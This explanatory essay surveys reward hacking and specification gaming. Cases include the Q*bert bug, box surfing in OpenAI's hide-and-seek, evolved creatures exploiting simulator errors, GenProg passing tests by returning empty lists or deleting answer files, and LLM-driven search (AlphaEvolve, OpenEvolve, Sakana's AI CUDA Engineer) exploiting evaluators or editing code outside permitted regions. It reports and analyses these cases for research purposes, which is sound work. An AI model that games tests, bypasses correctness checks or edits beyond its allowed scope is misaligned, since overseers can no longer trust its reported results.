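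Episode length may also matter, since both exploits earn more points the longer the game lasts. OpenAI had adjusted the maximum episode length during training and reported a Q*bert score of 147.5, below the 189 that Toromanoff and colleagues give for random play. Chrabaszcz and colleagues fixed the maximum at 25,000 decisions in their own version of OpenAI's method, and the early scores ranged from 1,250 to 8,275. They believe the fixed limit explains most of the difference between their results and OpenAI's across the eight games.

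Short episodes can also prevent discovery. Fuks and colleagues tested a schedule that starts with short episodes and gradually lengthens them. It improved scores in most of their nine games, which did not include Q*bert. In Space Invaders, however, after two hours of training the policies had never played long enough for the mothership to appear, and they scored slightly less than policies trained on full episodes.

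Predictability probably helped too. The standard Atari software is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result, and a policy can succeed by repeating a memorized sequence. Toromanoff and colleagues prevent this with "sticky actions", a rule that makes the game repeat the previous action 25% of the time. The blinking bug would probably be much harder to learn under that rule, because it depends on a particular sequence and failed in most evaluations after a slightly different start.

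### Games in which the same search got stuck

The canonical evolution strategy found a bug that players had missed for decades, but it failed to learn some basic skills. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air. In most runs of both evolution strategies, the agent learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until the oxygen ran out. The three canonical runs had final mean scores of 2,850, 1,203 and 947. Toromanoff and colleagues list a human baseline of about 42,000. In the racing game Enduro, most policies kept the car in the middle of the road, accelerated, and bounced off the cars in front. They scored between 69 and 87, compared with a human baseline of 861.

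Fuks and colleagues ran the canonical method five times on each game and got similar scores, averaging 1,914 in Seaquest and 79 in Enduro after 10 hours. The results above were therefore not just bad luck in three runs.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe both strategies as local optima that are easy to reach and hard to leave, because they score far more than random play. Surfacing for air probably raises the score only if the submarine surfaces at the right moment and then resumes fighting. A variant that only spends more time near the surface may shoot fewer enemies and fall out of the top 50. In Q*bert, by contrast, a variant could trigger the bug while doing something the search already rewarded.

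### Whether later agents used the bug

Several later agents got six-figure Q*bert scores with gradient-based learning. If they used the blinking bug, action noise can find it too. The best-documented is Ape-X, which Horgan, Quan and colleagues trained on 22.8 billion frames per game (*Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, 2018). It averaged 302,391 points on Q*bert when games began with a random delay, and 380,152 when they began from positions that human players had reached.

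Ape-X learns action values and explores by occasionally taking random actions, as Rainbow did in the gridworld boat race, but 360 copies of the agent gather experience at once. The probability of a random action ranges from 40% to less than 0.1% across the copies. Training clipped the rewards and limited episodes to 50,000 frames. Horgan and colleagues do not describe how the agent played Q*bert.

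The scores alone don't show whether a policy used the bug. If the evaluation games were as long as those of Chrabaszcz and colleagues, a policy that triggered the bug in about three games out of ten would average roughly 300,000. But a policy that played well for a long time without the bug could reach the same average, since Toromanoff and colleagues list a human record of 2.4 million for Q*bert.

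Tables of final scores also cannot show whether two successors of Ape-X, R2D2 and Agent57, earned their points from blinking platforms or from completed levels. R2D2 adds a form of memory to the network and, as *Acme* (2020) explains, replaces reward clipping with a transformation built into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. *Agent57* (2020) compares the two agents. Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames, according to *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023).

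Agents of this general kind do find other scoring loops. In Bank Heist, a bonus reappeared whenever the agent changed level, and Toromanoff and colleagues' agent collected it repeatedly until time ran out. They saw similar loops in four other games, but Q*bert is not one of them and does not appear in their list of bugs. They trained with sticky actions, so their agents may have had little chance of finding the blinking bug.

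Recordings of Ape-X, R2D2 and Agent57 playing Q*bert would show whether they triggered the bug. Scores from individual games would also help, because an agent that sometimes triggered it would probably have two clusters of scores, one in the thousands and one near the maximum the time limit allows.

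## How self-play led to box surfing in hide-and-seek

The Q*bert game stayed the same throughout training, but in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment each team's problem kept changing because its opponents were also improving. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes how two teams of simulated agents went through six strategies over hundreds of millions of games. The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The fifth was box surfing, in which a seeker stands on a box, holds on to it and rides it across the floor to the hiders' shelter.

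### The game and the training method

Each team has one to three agents. The play area contains three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. An episode lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and no agent earns any reward, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the objects. At each of the other 144 steps, every hider gets 1 point if the whole team is out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward. A team's return therefore lies between −144 and +144, apart from a 10-point penalty for straying too far from the play area. Agents get no direct reward for moving boxes or climbing ramps.

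An agent can push itself along the floor, turn, grab the closest object in front of it, and lock an object in place, all at the same time. A grabbed object stays attached until the agent lets go, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

Baker and colleagues trained the agents with PPO, the policy-gradient method behind the Sonic policy that slipped through walls. One network played both sides, with an input indicating its team. It explored through action noise, and the only explicit incentive for varied behaviour was an entropy term, the same kind of bonus that OpenAI's starter agent used. The term had a coefficient of 0.01, so for a yes-or-no action such as grabbing it was at most about 0.007. That was small compared with the advantages, which the training program rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The agents received no exploration bonus, which is extra reward for reaching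 new or hard-to-predict states.

The discount factor was 0.998 per step, which helped make preparation worthwhile. A reward 96 steps away keeps 83% of its value at that rate, compared with 38% at the 0.99 used in OpenAI's starter agent for racing games.

### Why a box can carry its rider

In the simulator, the move action applies a force directly to the agent's body, even when the agent is off the ground, and nothing pushes back on the box. If the agent is standing on a box and grabbing it, the box therefore moves with the agent. A person who tried this on a real crate would get nowhere, because their feet would push the crate back as hard as their hands pulled it forward.

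The boxes are too tall to climb without a ramp, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. To surf, a seeker therefore has to drag a box next to a ramp, run up the ramp, step onto the box, grab it, push towards the shelter and jump in. The simulator allowed all of these moves from the first episode.

Baker and colleagues list surfing as an example of how agents learned to exploit small inaccuracies in the environment. They also present it as one of the six strategies that show agents learning to use tools.

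### From chasing to surfing

The table shows roughly how much play it took for each strategy after the initial running and chasing to appear. The last episode count comes from Quanta Magazine, and the step counts are the episode counts multiplied by 240.

| Strategy | Episodes so far | Time steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders build forts from boxes and walls | 25 million | 6 billion |
| Seekers use ramps to get in | 100 million | 24 billion |
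| Hiders move the ramps away and lock them | 110 million | 26 billion |
| Seekers surf on boxes | 380 million | 91 billion |
| Hiders lock the boxes before building | 458 million | 110 billion |

Baker and colleagues plotted three independent runs but gave only one episode count for each stage. The counts are rough, since Baker and colleagues also report that their default set-up took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach ramp defence. At that speed, the 380 million episodes before surfing would take about four days. Surfing took nearly a thousand times as many steps as the 97 million actions in the week-long CoastRunners example, and each hide-and-seek step includes decisions by two to six agents.

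We can make sense of the order of the strategies by looking at how each one changed the other team's options. The explanation below is partly inference, because the researchers did not test every link in it.

Seekers are rewarded for chasing immediately, since every step with a hider in view earns them a point. Hiders can learn that boxes are useful almost as directly. A box that happens to block the seekers' view for 20 steps adds 40 points to each hider's return, because each of those steps changes from −1 to +1. In some simplified versions of the game, hiders never built forts and only carried boxes around as shields. This behaviour looks like a step towards building forts, since a hider that already carries a box only has to leave it in a useful place and lock it.

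Before hiders built sealed forts, a seeker that dragged a ramp around was wasting time it could have spent chasing. Against a sealed fort, a seeker outside loses a point at every step whether it chases or not, so it gives up nothing by playing with a ramp. If it gets over the wall with 50 steps left, it adds 100 points to its return.

The hiders responded after only about 10 million more episodes. They could already drag and lock objects, and now they dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.

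A locked ramp cannot move, but seekers can still climb it. By this stage they could also drag an object to a chosen place and jump down into a shelter. The shared network had already learned to handle boxes while playing as a hider. Baker and colleagues also trained agents with separate networks, which went through all six stages but needed more experience. This is consistent with skills carrying over between roles, but it could be partly because each separate network had less play to learn from.

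Two parts of box surfing were probably new to the seekers: bringing a box to a ramp, and pushing while standing on the box. As long as a seeker could take a ramp to the fort, a slow, badly steered surf would usually score below the seeker's average. Once the hiders locked the ramps far away, the same surf could score above average and be reinforced. Even a short ride may have earned some reward, because a seeker on a box can look over walls, according to Quanta Magazine.

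Surfing seems to have depended on a defence that left the ramps usable, and a simpler version of the game supports this account. In the "quadrant" environment, agents can lock boxes but not ramps, so the hiders drag the single ramp into their room before they block the doors. This leaves the seekers nothing to climb, and the progression ended at ramp defence. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also lists four stages for a quadrant game with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp.

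Locking the boxes was an incomplete defence. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a single hider, but one or two hiders often ran out of time. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock boxes, so surfing probably still worked in many games.

### What progress depended on

Box surfing appeared about 270 million episodes after ramp defence. Anyone who had stopped the experiment after 200 million episodes would have seen no new strategy in the last 90 million and might have concluded that the agents had found every strategy the game allowed.

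The agents also needed large batches of experience for each update. The default batch contained 64,000 chunks of play, each ten steps long. Halving it to 32,000 made little difference to the number of episodes needed for ramp defence, but runs with 16,000 and 8,000 did not reach ramp defence in the allotted number of episodes, according to OpenAI's post on the experiment. Baker and colleagues wrote that these runs "never converged", but the post's wording leaves open whether they would have reached ramp defence with more time.

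A larger batch makes each update less noisy, because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The estimated direction of improvement is about 2.8 times as noisy with a batch of 8,000 as with a batch of 64,000. Batch size does not change how randomly an agent acts, so the small-batch agents may well have found useful moves with ramps by chance but failed to learn them because the updates were too noisy.

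The value function, the network whose estimates are used to compute the advantages, mattered for a similar reason. During training, Baker and colleagues gave it the full state of the game, including objects and agents hidden from the policy. When they restricted it to what the agent could see, training never got past ramp use on the same computing budget. A seeker outside a closed fort cannot tell how many hiders are inside or where they are, so an estimate based on its view alone will often be wrong. Those errors make it harder to tell which actions helped.

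Neither result shows what would happen with less exploration. Baker and colleagues report no runs with a different entropy coefficient, which would have been the most direct test.

They did vary how much the world changed between episodes:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
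| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that randomness helps the strategies to emerge. It could do so because some episodes will happen to start with a box next to a ramp, or a ramp next to a wall. The table is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it first appears. With random walls, agents reached all six stages even when the team size and the number and shapes of the boxes were fixed. The number of stages dropped only in games without walls, and removing the walls also changes the task, because hiders must then build a whole enclosure out of boxes. A lone hider has 96 steps to do this.

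The agents also needed far more experience when each one had its own lock instead of sharing locks with its team. The minimum number of elongated boxes had a similarly large effect.

### Exploration bonuses and objects

Baker and colleagues also trained agents on exploration bonuses instead of the hide-and-seek reward. The main method counts how often an agent has reached each state and gives a bonus of 0.1/√N for a state with count N, so the bonus falls from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth.

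The agents' behavior depended on how the state was defined. They moved around and shifted boxes most when the state included only the boxes' positions on the floor. They moved boxes much less when the state also included rotation and velocity, or when it covered everything that one to three agents could observe. Random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching states where one network still predicts another's output badly, did slightly better than count-based exploration using the full observations.

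The sizes of these state spaces suggest why. The method divides each quantity into 30 intervals, so a box's two coordinates give 900 combinations. Adding one angle and three velocities would give 30⁶, or 729 million. Almost any movement then produces a state the agent has never counted, so it can collect the bonus without going near a box.

Self-play guided the agents' exploration without anyone having to specify what was interesting. The seekers had a reason to investigate ramps when forts blocked their way, and boxes when they could no longer reach the ramps. However, the comparison was between self-play and exploration bonuses, and did not include a combination of the two. If the hide-and-seek reward had included a bonus for moving boxes to new positions, the agents might have discovered surfing much sooner.

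### How rare was the first surf?

Suppose that a seeker completes a surf by accident once in 100 million episodes, on average. The discovery formula then gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 380 million episodes. This calculation assumes the rate, so it doesn't show that the agents needed 380 million episodes because surfing was about that rare.

But the probability of surfing must have changed during training. If it was one in a billion per episode for the first 100 million episodes, before seekers learned to use ramps, and one in 10 million afterwards (again, invented numbers), the chance of a surf would be only about 10% in those first 100 million episodes and 95% in the next 30 million. The first surf would then probably come about 250 million episodes before the strategy took hold.

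Baker and colleagues do not report when a seeker first surfed. Their count of 380 million episodes marks when seekers had learned to surf, so it includes both the wait for a first success and the time needed to make surfing a habit. The second part could have been long. The training buffer held 320,000 ten-step chunks, so a surf lasting 100 steps would fill ten of them, or one in 32,000. The program used each chunk in at most four rounds of optimization before discarding it. PPO's objective also gives no extra credit for raising an action's probability by more than 20% in one update. Raising it a hundredfold would take about 25 such increases, and each would need successful surfs in the data.

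Comparing when surfing first appeared in separate runs would help distinguish a rare accident from gradual learning. If surfing had a constant probability of one in 100 million per episode, the earliest and latest first surfs in three runs would be about 150 million episodes apart on average. A much smaller gap would suggest that earlier skills made the discovery nearly inevitable once the ramps were locked.

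### Other exploits and an unexpected trap

The agents found other flaws too. Baker and colleagues mention hiders that ran away from the play area while shielding themselves with boxes, and agents that exploited inaccuracies in the physics. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell how hiders fled in an early version without a boundary, and how agents forced ramps through walls. Fleeing was probably much easier to find than surfing, because hiders learn to run away at the very start of training, and on an unbounded floor they only had to keep running.

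The researchers also invented a food-protection game. Seekers earned 3 points for each of 50 food pellets they collected, and the hiders lost as many. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort over the food. After about 70 billion training samples, the hiders had instead learned to push the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, while the seekers could not move, and wall them in with long boxes. Two hiders pushed, and a third followed at a distance with a box to close the trap.

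This strategy relied on the rules of the game rather than an error in the physics. Seekers were frozen for the first 100 steps, and hiders were allowed to move them.

A penalty for standing too close to the walls slowed the discovery but did not prevent it. The trap appeared after 35 billion samples with no penalty, 70 billion with a penalty that applied only after the preparation phase, and 140 billion with one that applied throughout the episode. In the last case, the hiders learned to stay near the centre and use a long box to push the seekers from a distance.

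In another variant, a small increase in difficulty did stop the agents from learning the strategy they needed. Hiders could earn extra reward from food that kept reappearing in random places within a central square, so they needed a fort large enough to cover the whole square. They learned to build one after 15 billion samples when the square's side was a sixth of the play area's, and after 45 billion when it was a fifth. When it was a quarter, they settled on a small fort for themselves and ignored the food.

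### Faster runs and partial replications

*SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes a training system that matched OpenAI's result up to five times as fast in clock time. Yi Wu, one of the system's developers, had also worked on the original experiment. The paper lists four stages, the last of which is hiders locking the ramps, so the speed-up does not show how reliably box surfing follows.

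Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt the game to run at 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics card. They estimate that one card could complete all the stages, about 115 billion steps, in a day and a half. They projected this from the simulator's speed and did not train agents that far. They also estimate that forts and ramp use would appear in under four hours. That figure seems to count simulation alone, because 24 billion steps take about three and a half hours to simulate at that speed, and simulation took up only 54% of the time in their preliminary training runs.

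A curriculum can also reduce the amount of experience needed. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) isolates ramp use by giving one seeker a ramp and placing an immobile hider in a closed room. After 25 million time steps, the best method succeeded 99.7% of the time, while the other four ranged from 6% to 77%. In the full game, 25 million steps would be only about 104,000 episodes. The curriculum favours easy starting points, with the ramp already against the wall and the seeker beside it. Like the help Salimans and Chen gave their agent in Montezuma's Revenge, these starting points directly provide the intermediate steps that self-play has to create.

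Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, tried a variant with flying agents. They left out the ramps, because a flying seeker does not need one, and rewarded hiders for blocking doors and windows. The hiders learned to block the openings after 2.3 million steps when the rooms became harder in stages. Without the stages, they had learned only to run away by 3.3 million steps. The paper compares the 2.3 million steps with 25 million in the original, but the original figure was 25 million episodes, or about 6 billion steps. The tasks are also too different for either ratio to measure efficiency.

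The newest version replaces most of the blind search with prior knowledge. In *AgentGarten* (2026), a pretrained AI model plays one hider against one seeker, sees the world through generated images, and acts by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each side reviews its attempts and saves lessons for the next. Hiders built shelters by round 4 and seekers used ramps by round 10, within 50 games. The developers caution against using these results to compare learning efficiency directly, since their agents already knew a good deal about objects and tools.

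They report no box surfing. An agent with general knowledge can think of using a ramp when it faces a wall, but it probably wouldn't think of surfing, because a real crate doesn't move when someone standing on it pulls on it. The agent might need to notice the simulator's odd physics by accident before it could use them.

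## How artificial evolution found flaws in physics simulators and tests

Artificial evolution can change an agent's body, which stayed the same throughout training for the hide-and-seek agents. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) bred simulated creatures made of jointed blocks to swim, walk, jump and follow a light. Lehman and colleagues, whose collection of anecdotes also covers the Q*bert bug, report that some of these creatures moved by exploiting errors in the simulated physics. The same kind of search can breed computer programs, some of which have passed their tests by returning an empty list or deleting the correct answers.

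### Mutation, testing and selection

Each of Sims's creatures grows from a genotype, a coded description of its blocks, its joints and the controller that drives them. Sims typically kept 300 genotypes at a time and repeated four steps:

1. Build each creature and simulate it for about ten seconds.
2. Give it a score, called its fitness, such as its swimming speed.
3. Keep the best fifth, 60 creatures, and discard the rest.
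4. Fill the 240 empty places with offspring of the survivors, giving fitter parents more offspring.

About 40% of the offspring have one parent, and the others combine two. Random mutations usually make small changes to the size of a block, the range of a joint or a number in the controller. They can also add, remove or reconnect parts.

Sims ran many separate evolutions of 50 to 100 generations each. A run of 100 generations used at most 30,000 tests and took about three hours on a computer with 32 processors. Box surfing, by comparison, took 380 million episodes. But Sims's figures describe the finished system, and neither Sims nor Lehman and colleagues report how many generations the physics exploits took.

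This kind of search is good at keeping what it finds, because Sims's survivors stay in the population unchanged. The evolution strategy that played Q*bert instead averaged its best variants and discarded the originals. In Sims's search, a survivor that scores ten times as much as each of the other 59 also gets about 35 of the 240 offspring. Most of those offspring may be worse than their parent, but this doesn't affect the parent.

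Evolving the body also lets the search change the number, size and weight of the parts, whereas a fixed robot's controller only sets the forces at its joints. A simulator may use the parts' properties to determine how strong a muscle is, when two parts collide, or even how finely to calculate the motion.

### Swimmers that gained energy from calculation errors

A physics simulator advances in small time steps. Sims's simulator first used Euler's method, which takes the velocity and force at the start of a step and applies them for the whole step. For a body part swinging on a spring, with position x, velocity v, time step h and angular frequency ω (2π times the number of swings per second), the method gives

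x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n

v_{n+1} = v_n − h ω² x_n.

The part's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x², which should stay constant. Substituting the two formulas shows that every step multiplies it by 1 + h²ω² instead. With 1,000 steps per second, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second. If it swings five times a second, its energy grows by a factor of 2.7 each second.

Some of Sims's swimmers exploited errors of this kind by quickly twitching small body parts, which propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The search could have found this exploit gradually. In the spring formula, which leaves out muscles and water resistance, the energy gained per second grows with the square of the frequency, so a mutation that makes a fin flap slightly faster would bring slightly more free energy.

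Shrinking the fin may have helped as well. In the version Sims published, a muscle's maximum strength depended on the largest cross-section of the two parts it joined. Halving the length, width and thickness of a fin on a large body would leave the muscle just as strong and cut the fin's weight to an eighth, so the fin could move much faster. But a smaller fin also pushes less water, so shrinking it would help only once the free energy outweighed the lost thrust. Lehman and colleagues do not describe the intermediate creatures, so this route is a reconstruction.

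### Jumpers that set off a collision bug

When Sims evolved simulated creatures to jump, some exploited a bug in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the bug threw it into the air.

A near miss presumably earned nothing extra, as with the wall flaw in Sonic, but the search had many chances to hit the bug. At 30 frames per second, 300 creatures produce 90,000 frames per generation, and creatures with random controllers often hit themselves. If one frame in a million contained the right contact (an invented rate), the search would have a 59% chance of finding the bug within ten generations.

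The scoring rule may have given the first success more weight. Sims describes measuring a jump by either the maximum height of the creature's lowest part or the average height of that part over the whole test. With the maximum, one accidental launch gets the full score whatever the creature does for the rest of the ten seconds, while with the average, a half-second launch affects only a twentieth of the score. Mutations that made the collision more reliable or more violent could then raise the score step by step.

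### Soft robots that changed the simulator's time step

Cheney and colleagues evolved the shapes of soft robots built from small cells, some of which contract like muscles. To save computing time, their simulator estimated from the number of cells how finely it needed to calculate the motion, and used longer time steps for smaller robots.

The search found robots with only a few cells. The simulator used long time steps for these robots, so their bottom cells could sink into the floor before it detected the collision. It then pushed the cells back out, which gave the robots free energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

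A cell moving down at speed v can sink up to v × h into the floor during a time step of length h. If the simulator pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so a step twice as long can return up to four times as much. For a robot that already bounces a little, losing a cell lengthens the step and so makes each bounce slightly stronger, but the robot may also lose a muscle. As with the fins, robots may have done worse over some range of smaller sizes, and the search would have needed a larger mutation to get past it.

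Only a search that changes the body can use this flaw. If the robot has a fixed number of cells, its controller cannot change the time step. The controller might still make the robot bounce off the floor, but it could not make the error bigger.

### Flaws in the score and flaws in the simulator

Sims scored his first walkers on their average speed over ten seconds, and the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some added a somersault to get farther. These creatures did not exploit any error in the physics.

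Evolution can reach this exploit gradually, because each increase in height raises the creature's score. When a pole tips over around its foot, its centre of mass moves sideways by half the pole's height. Averaged over ten seconds, that is 5 centimetres per second for a one-metre pole and 10 for a two-metre pole. The creature needs no controller to fall, while walking requires several joints to move in a useful order before it beats falling.

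A real tower would fall in the same way, so a more accurate simulator would not have helped, and Sims had to change the test. For the twitching swimmers, by contrast, swimming speed was a reasonable measure, but the simulator calculated it incorrectly.

Krcah, who bred jumping creatures in a different simulator, had trouble with the score twice. The first version measured the maximum height of a creature's centre of gravity. Most creatures stood about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but the search occasionally produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then measured how high a creature raised the block that had started lowest. The search now produced long poles with a heavy head, which kicked off the ground, fell head first and swung their foot into the air. They scored nearly ten times as much as the earlier jumpers.

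| Behaviour | Flaw | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's walkers fall over | Score | They let each creature settle before measuring its speed |
| Krcah's towers stand still | Score | They measured the block that started lowest |
| Krcah's poles somersault | Score | Not reported |
| Sims's swimmers twitch | Simulator | They fixed the error; the published version adapts its time step |
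| Sims's jumpers hit themselves | Simulator | They fixed the collision error |
| Cheney's robots vibrate | Simulator | They added damping at the floor, raised the minimum size and adjusted the time step |

Sims's published measure, the height of the creature's lowest part, might have stopped Krcah's poles. If "lowest part" means whichever part is lowest at each moment, a pole standing upside down scores almost nothing.

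Sometimes the simulator also provides the fitness score. Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search scored each arrangement using their model of the forces between atoms. It put all the atoms in the same place. After the physicists ruled that out, the search found a result that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

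### Programs that passed their tests without doing the job

Some exploits took very little search to find. In 1997, Feldt evolved software to control a brake for aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected to need many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The programs created a force too large for the computer to store, so its value rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated zero stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot.

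Gradual improvement probably could not have led to this exploit. More force means more stress, and so a worse score, until the number overflows. A search that improved a sensible brake in small steps would therefore move away from the exploit. But any large enough force might work, and a starting population of random programs is likely to include some that produce extreme forces. If one random program in 200 produced a large enough force, a population of 500 would have a 92% chance of containing at least one.

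The way a program encodes its output can also make extreme values easier to produce. In a class competition at the University of Texas at Austin, also in 1997, students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved network won many games by playing a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The network used an exponential function to choose coordinates. With such a function, an internal signal of 5 gives a coordinate of about 150, and a signal of 20 gives one of about 485 million.

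GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs, and a repair's fitness is the number of tests the repaired program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. This was probably a much smaller change than correcting the sorting code, and it passed every test at once.

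In another experiment, fitness depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. One program had deleted the files when it ran, and programs received full marks when there was nothing to compare. The files stayed missing, so every later program benefited, whether or not it had inherited the exploit. Restoring the files before each test would have limited the benefit to programs that deleted them, preserving the score differences that selection depends on.

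An exploit can also develop in stages as researchers close off earlier versions. Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent mutations that made them copy faster. Ofria's system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

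Ofria then gave the test the same varied inputs as the normal environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally stopped this by tracking copying rates down each family line and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

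### Why an unexpected strategy can be easy to find

Watson and Ficici's light-seeking robots show that a strategy can surprise researchers and still be the easiest one to find. Each robot had two wheels and two light sensors, and evolution set the strength of the connections between them. The researchers wanted to see whether evolution would find a classic design in which each sensor drives the opposite wheel, so that the robot steers smoothly towards the light. Many of the robots instead reached the light by spinning in loops.

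Spinning involved no flaw in the score or the hardware. It worked at higher speeds than the classic design, coped better with differences between robots and was less likely to get stuck in corners. Watson and Ficici found that an extremely large share of the possible connection strengths produced spinning, while only a tiny share had the delicate balance that the classic design needed.

If 30% of all settings made a robot spin towards the light and 0.1% made it steer smoothly, a random population of 50 would contain about 15 spinners but have only a 5% chance of containing a smooth steerer. Mutation also favours spinning, because a small change to a spinner usually produces another spinner, which may curve a little more or less tightly, while a small change to a smooth steerer often ruins it.

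The falling towers and Feldt's brake probably worked the same way, because many body shapes fall over and many numbers are too large to store. Designers picture one good solution and judge how hard it would be to find, but the search samples from everything that scores well.

Artificial evolution can also reach a behaviour without improving at every step. Lenski and colleagues repeatedly evolved populations of digital organisms to see whether they would come to perform a complex logical function, and about half did. Some of the successful family lines included harmful mutations, and two of those mutations cut fitness in half.

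### How Lehman and colleagues gathered the cases

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers in the field, received 90 submissions, and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts are first-hand, but many leave out the population size and the number of generations. The collection also omits a count of the runs in which nothing unusual happened, so the share of runs that find an exploit cannot be calculated from it.

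The collection favours striking cases, and ordinary journal papers leave most cases out. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers who find an exploit usually fix the bug and report only the final experiment.

### When a language model proposes the mutations

Newer systems evolve programs by asking a language model to rewrite them. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and asks the model for new versions of some of the better ones. An evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores each version. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) compares this to reinforcement learning in which the program is the state, an edit is the action and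 the score is the reward.

The model can make much larger useful changes than random mutation can. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve uses thousands of model samples, while an earlier system, FunSearch, used millions. Larger changes can also reach exploits that have no intermediate steps. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one AlphaEvolve user says the system created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Random edits would almost never produce that, and a half-finished version would probably crash. A model that has learned from large amounts of code can write it in one attempt.

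Search can still reach other exploits gradually. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the evaluator instead of real solutions. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked a condition only at separate points, although it should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 1,000 points. A function that dips below zero only between those points will pass, and if deeper dips improve the score, the search can deepen them a little at a time.

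Their discussion does not give the number of affected runs or the number of samples before a loophole appeared. They recommend a more careful evaluator to prevent such loopholes. For example, when searching for the largest object that fits round two bends in a corridor, they moved the object in very small steps and rigorously checked which of its points stayed inside throughout.

A search can go wrong when its test is too narrow, even if the instructions are correct. For a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad about tiling an n × n grid, Georgiev and colleagues asked for a program that worked for every n but scored it only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for every perfect square, but the program they examined gave inconsistent results for other values of n.

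*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* calls reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. Its researchers added a second AI agent that reviewed each evaluator before the search began, using a list of loopholes the AlphaEvolve team knew. The agent caught common problems, but new exploits still often appeared during the search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports unintentional reward hacking, in its case when researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals.

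*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) is one of the few papers to report when an exploit appeared. The researchers used OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, to evolve programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in memory when space is limited. The evaluator did not check whether a program stayed within its memory budget, so a program could score well by keeping too much. The researchers added the check, corrected the evolved programs and retested them.

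A second exploit, at iteration 1,264 of another run, altered code outside the part of the program that was allowed to change. OpenEvolve lets users mark that part, but it did not enforce the marks when it applied the model's edits, and its standard prompt did not mention them. The search had meanwhile dropped the best legitimate program, found at iteration 1,073. The researchers discarded the exploit and reported that earlier program.

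### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built a similar system to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) ran it on the 250 tasks of the KernelBench benchmark. For each task, the system starts from a working kernel. In every round, it shows language models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for four new ones. It checks each new kernel's output against a reference program and measures how fast the kernel runs.

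The system found a way for some kernels to avoid the correctness check, which Lange and colleagues call a memory exploit. An outside Twitter user helped identify it after testing the kernels, and the team then made the evaluator more robust. Lange and colleagues report that the exploit affected a small percentage of cases, while Import AI (2025) quotes a vaguer description, "in a number of cases". Neither source gives the number of samples before the exploit first appeared. The paper's comparisons of settings ran to about 40 samples per task, so the exploit may have taken far fewer attempts to find than those in games.

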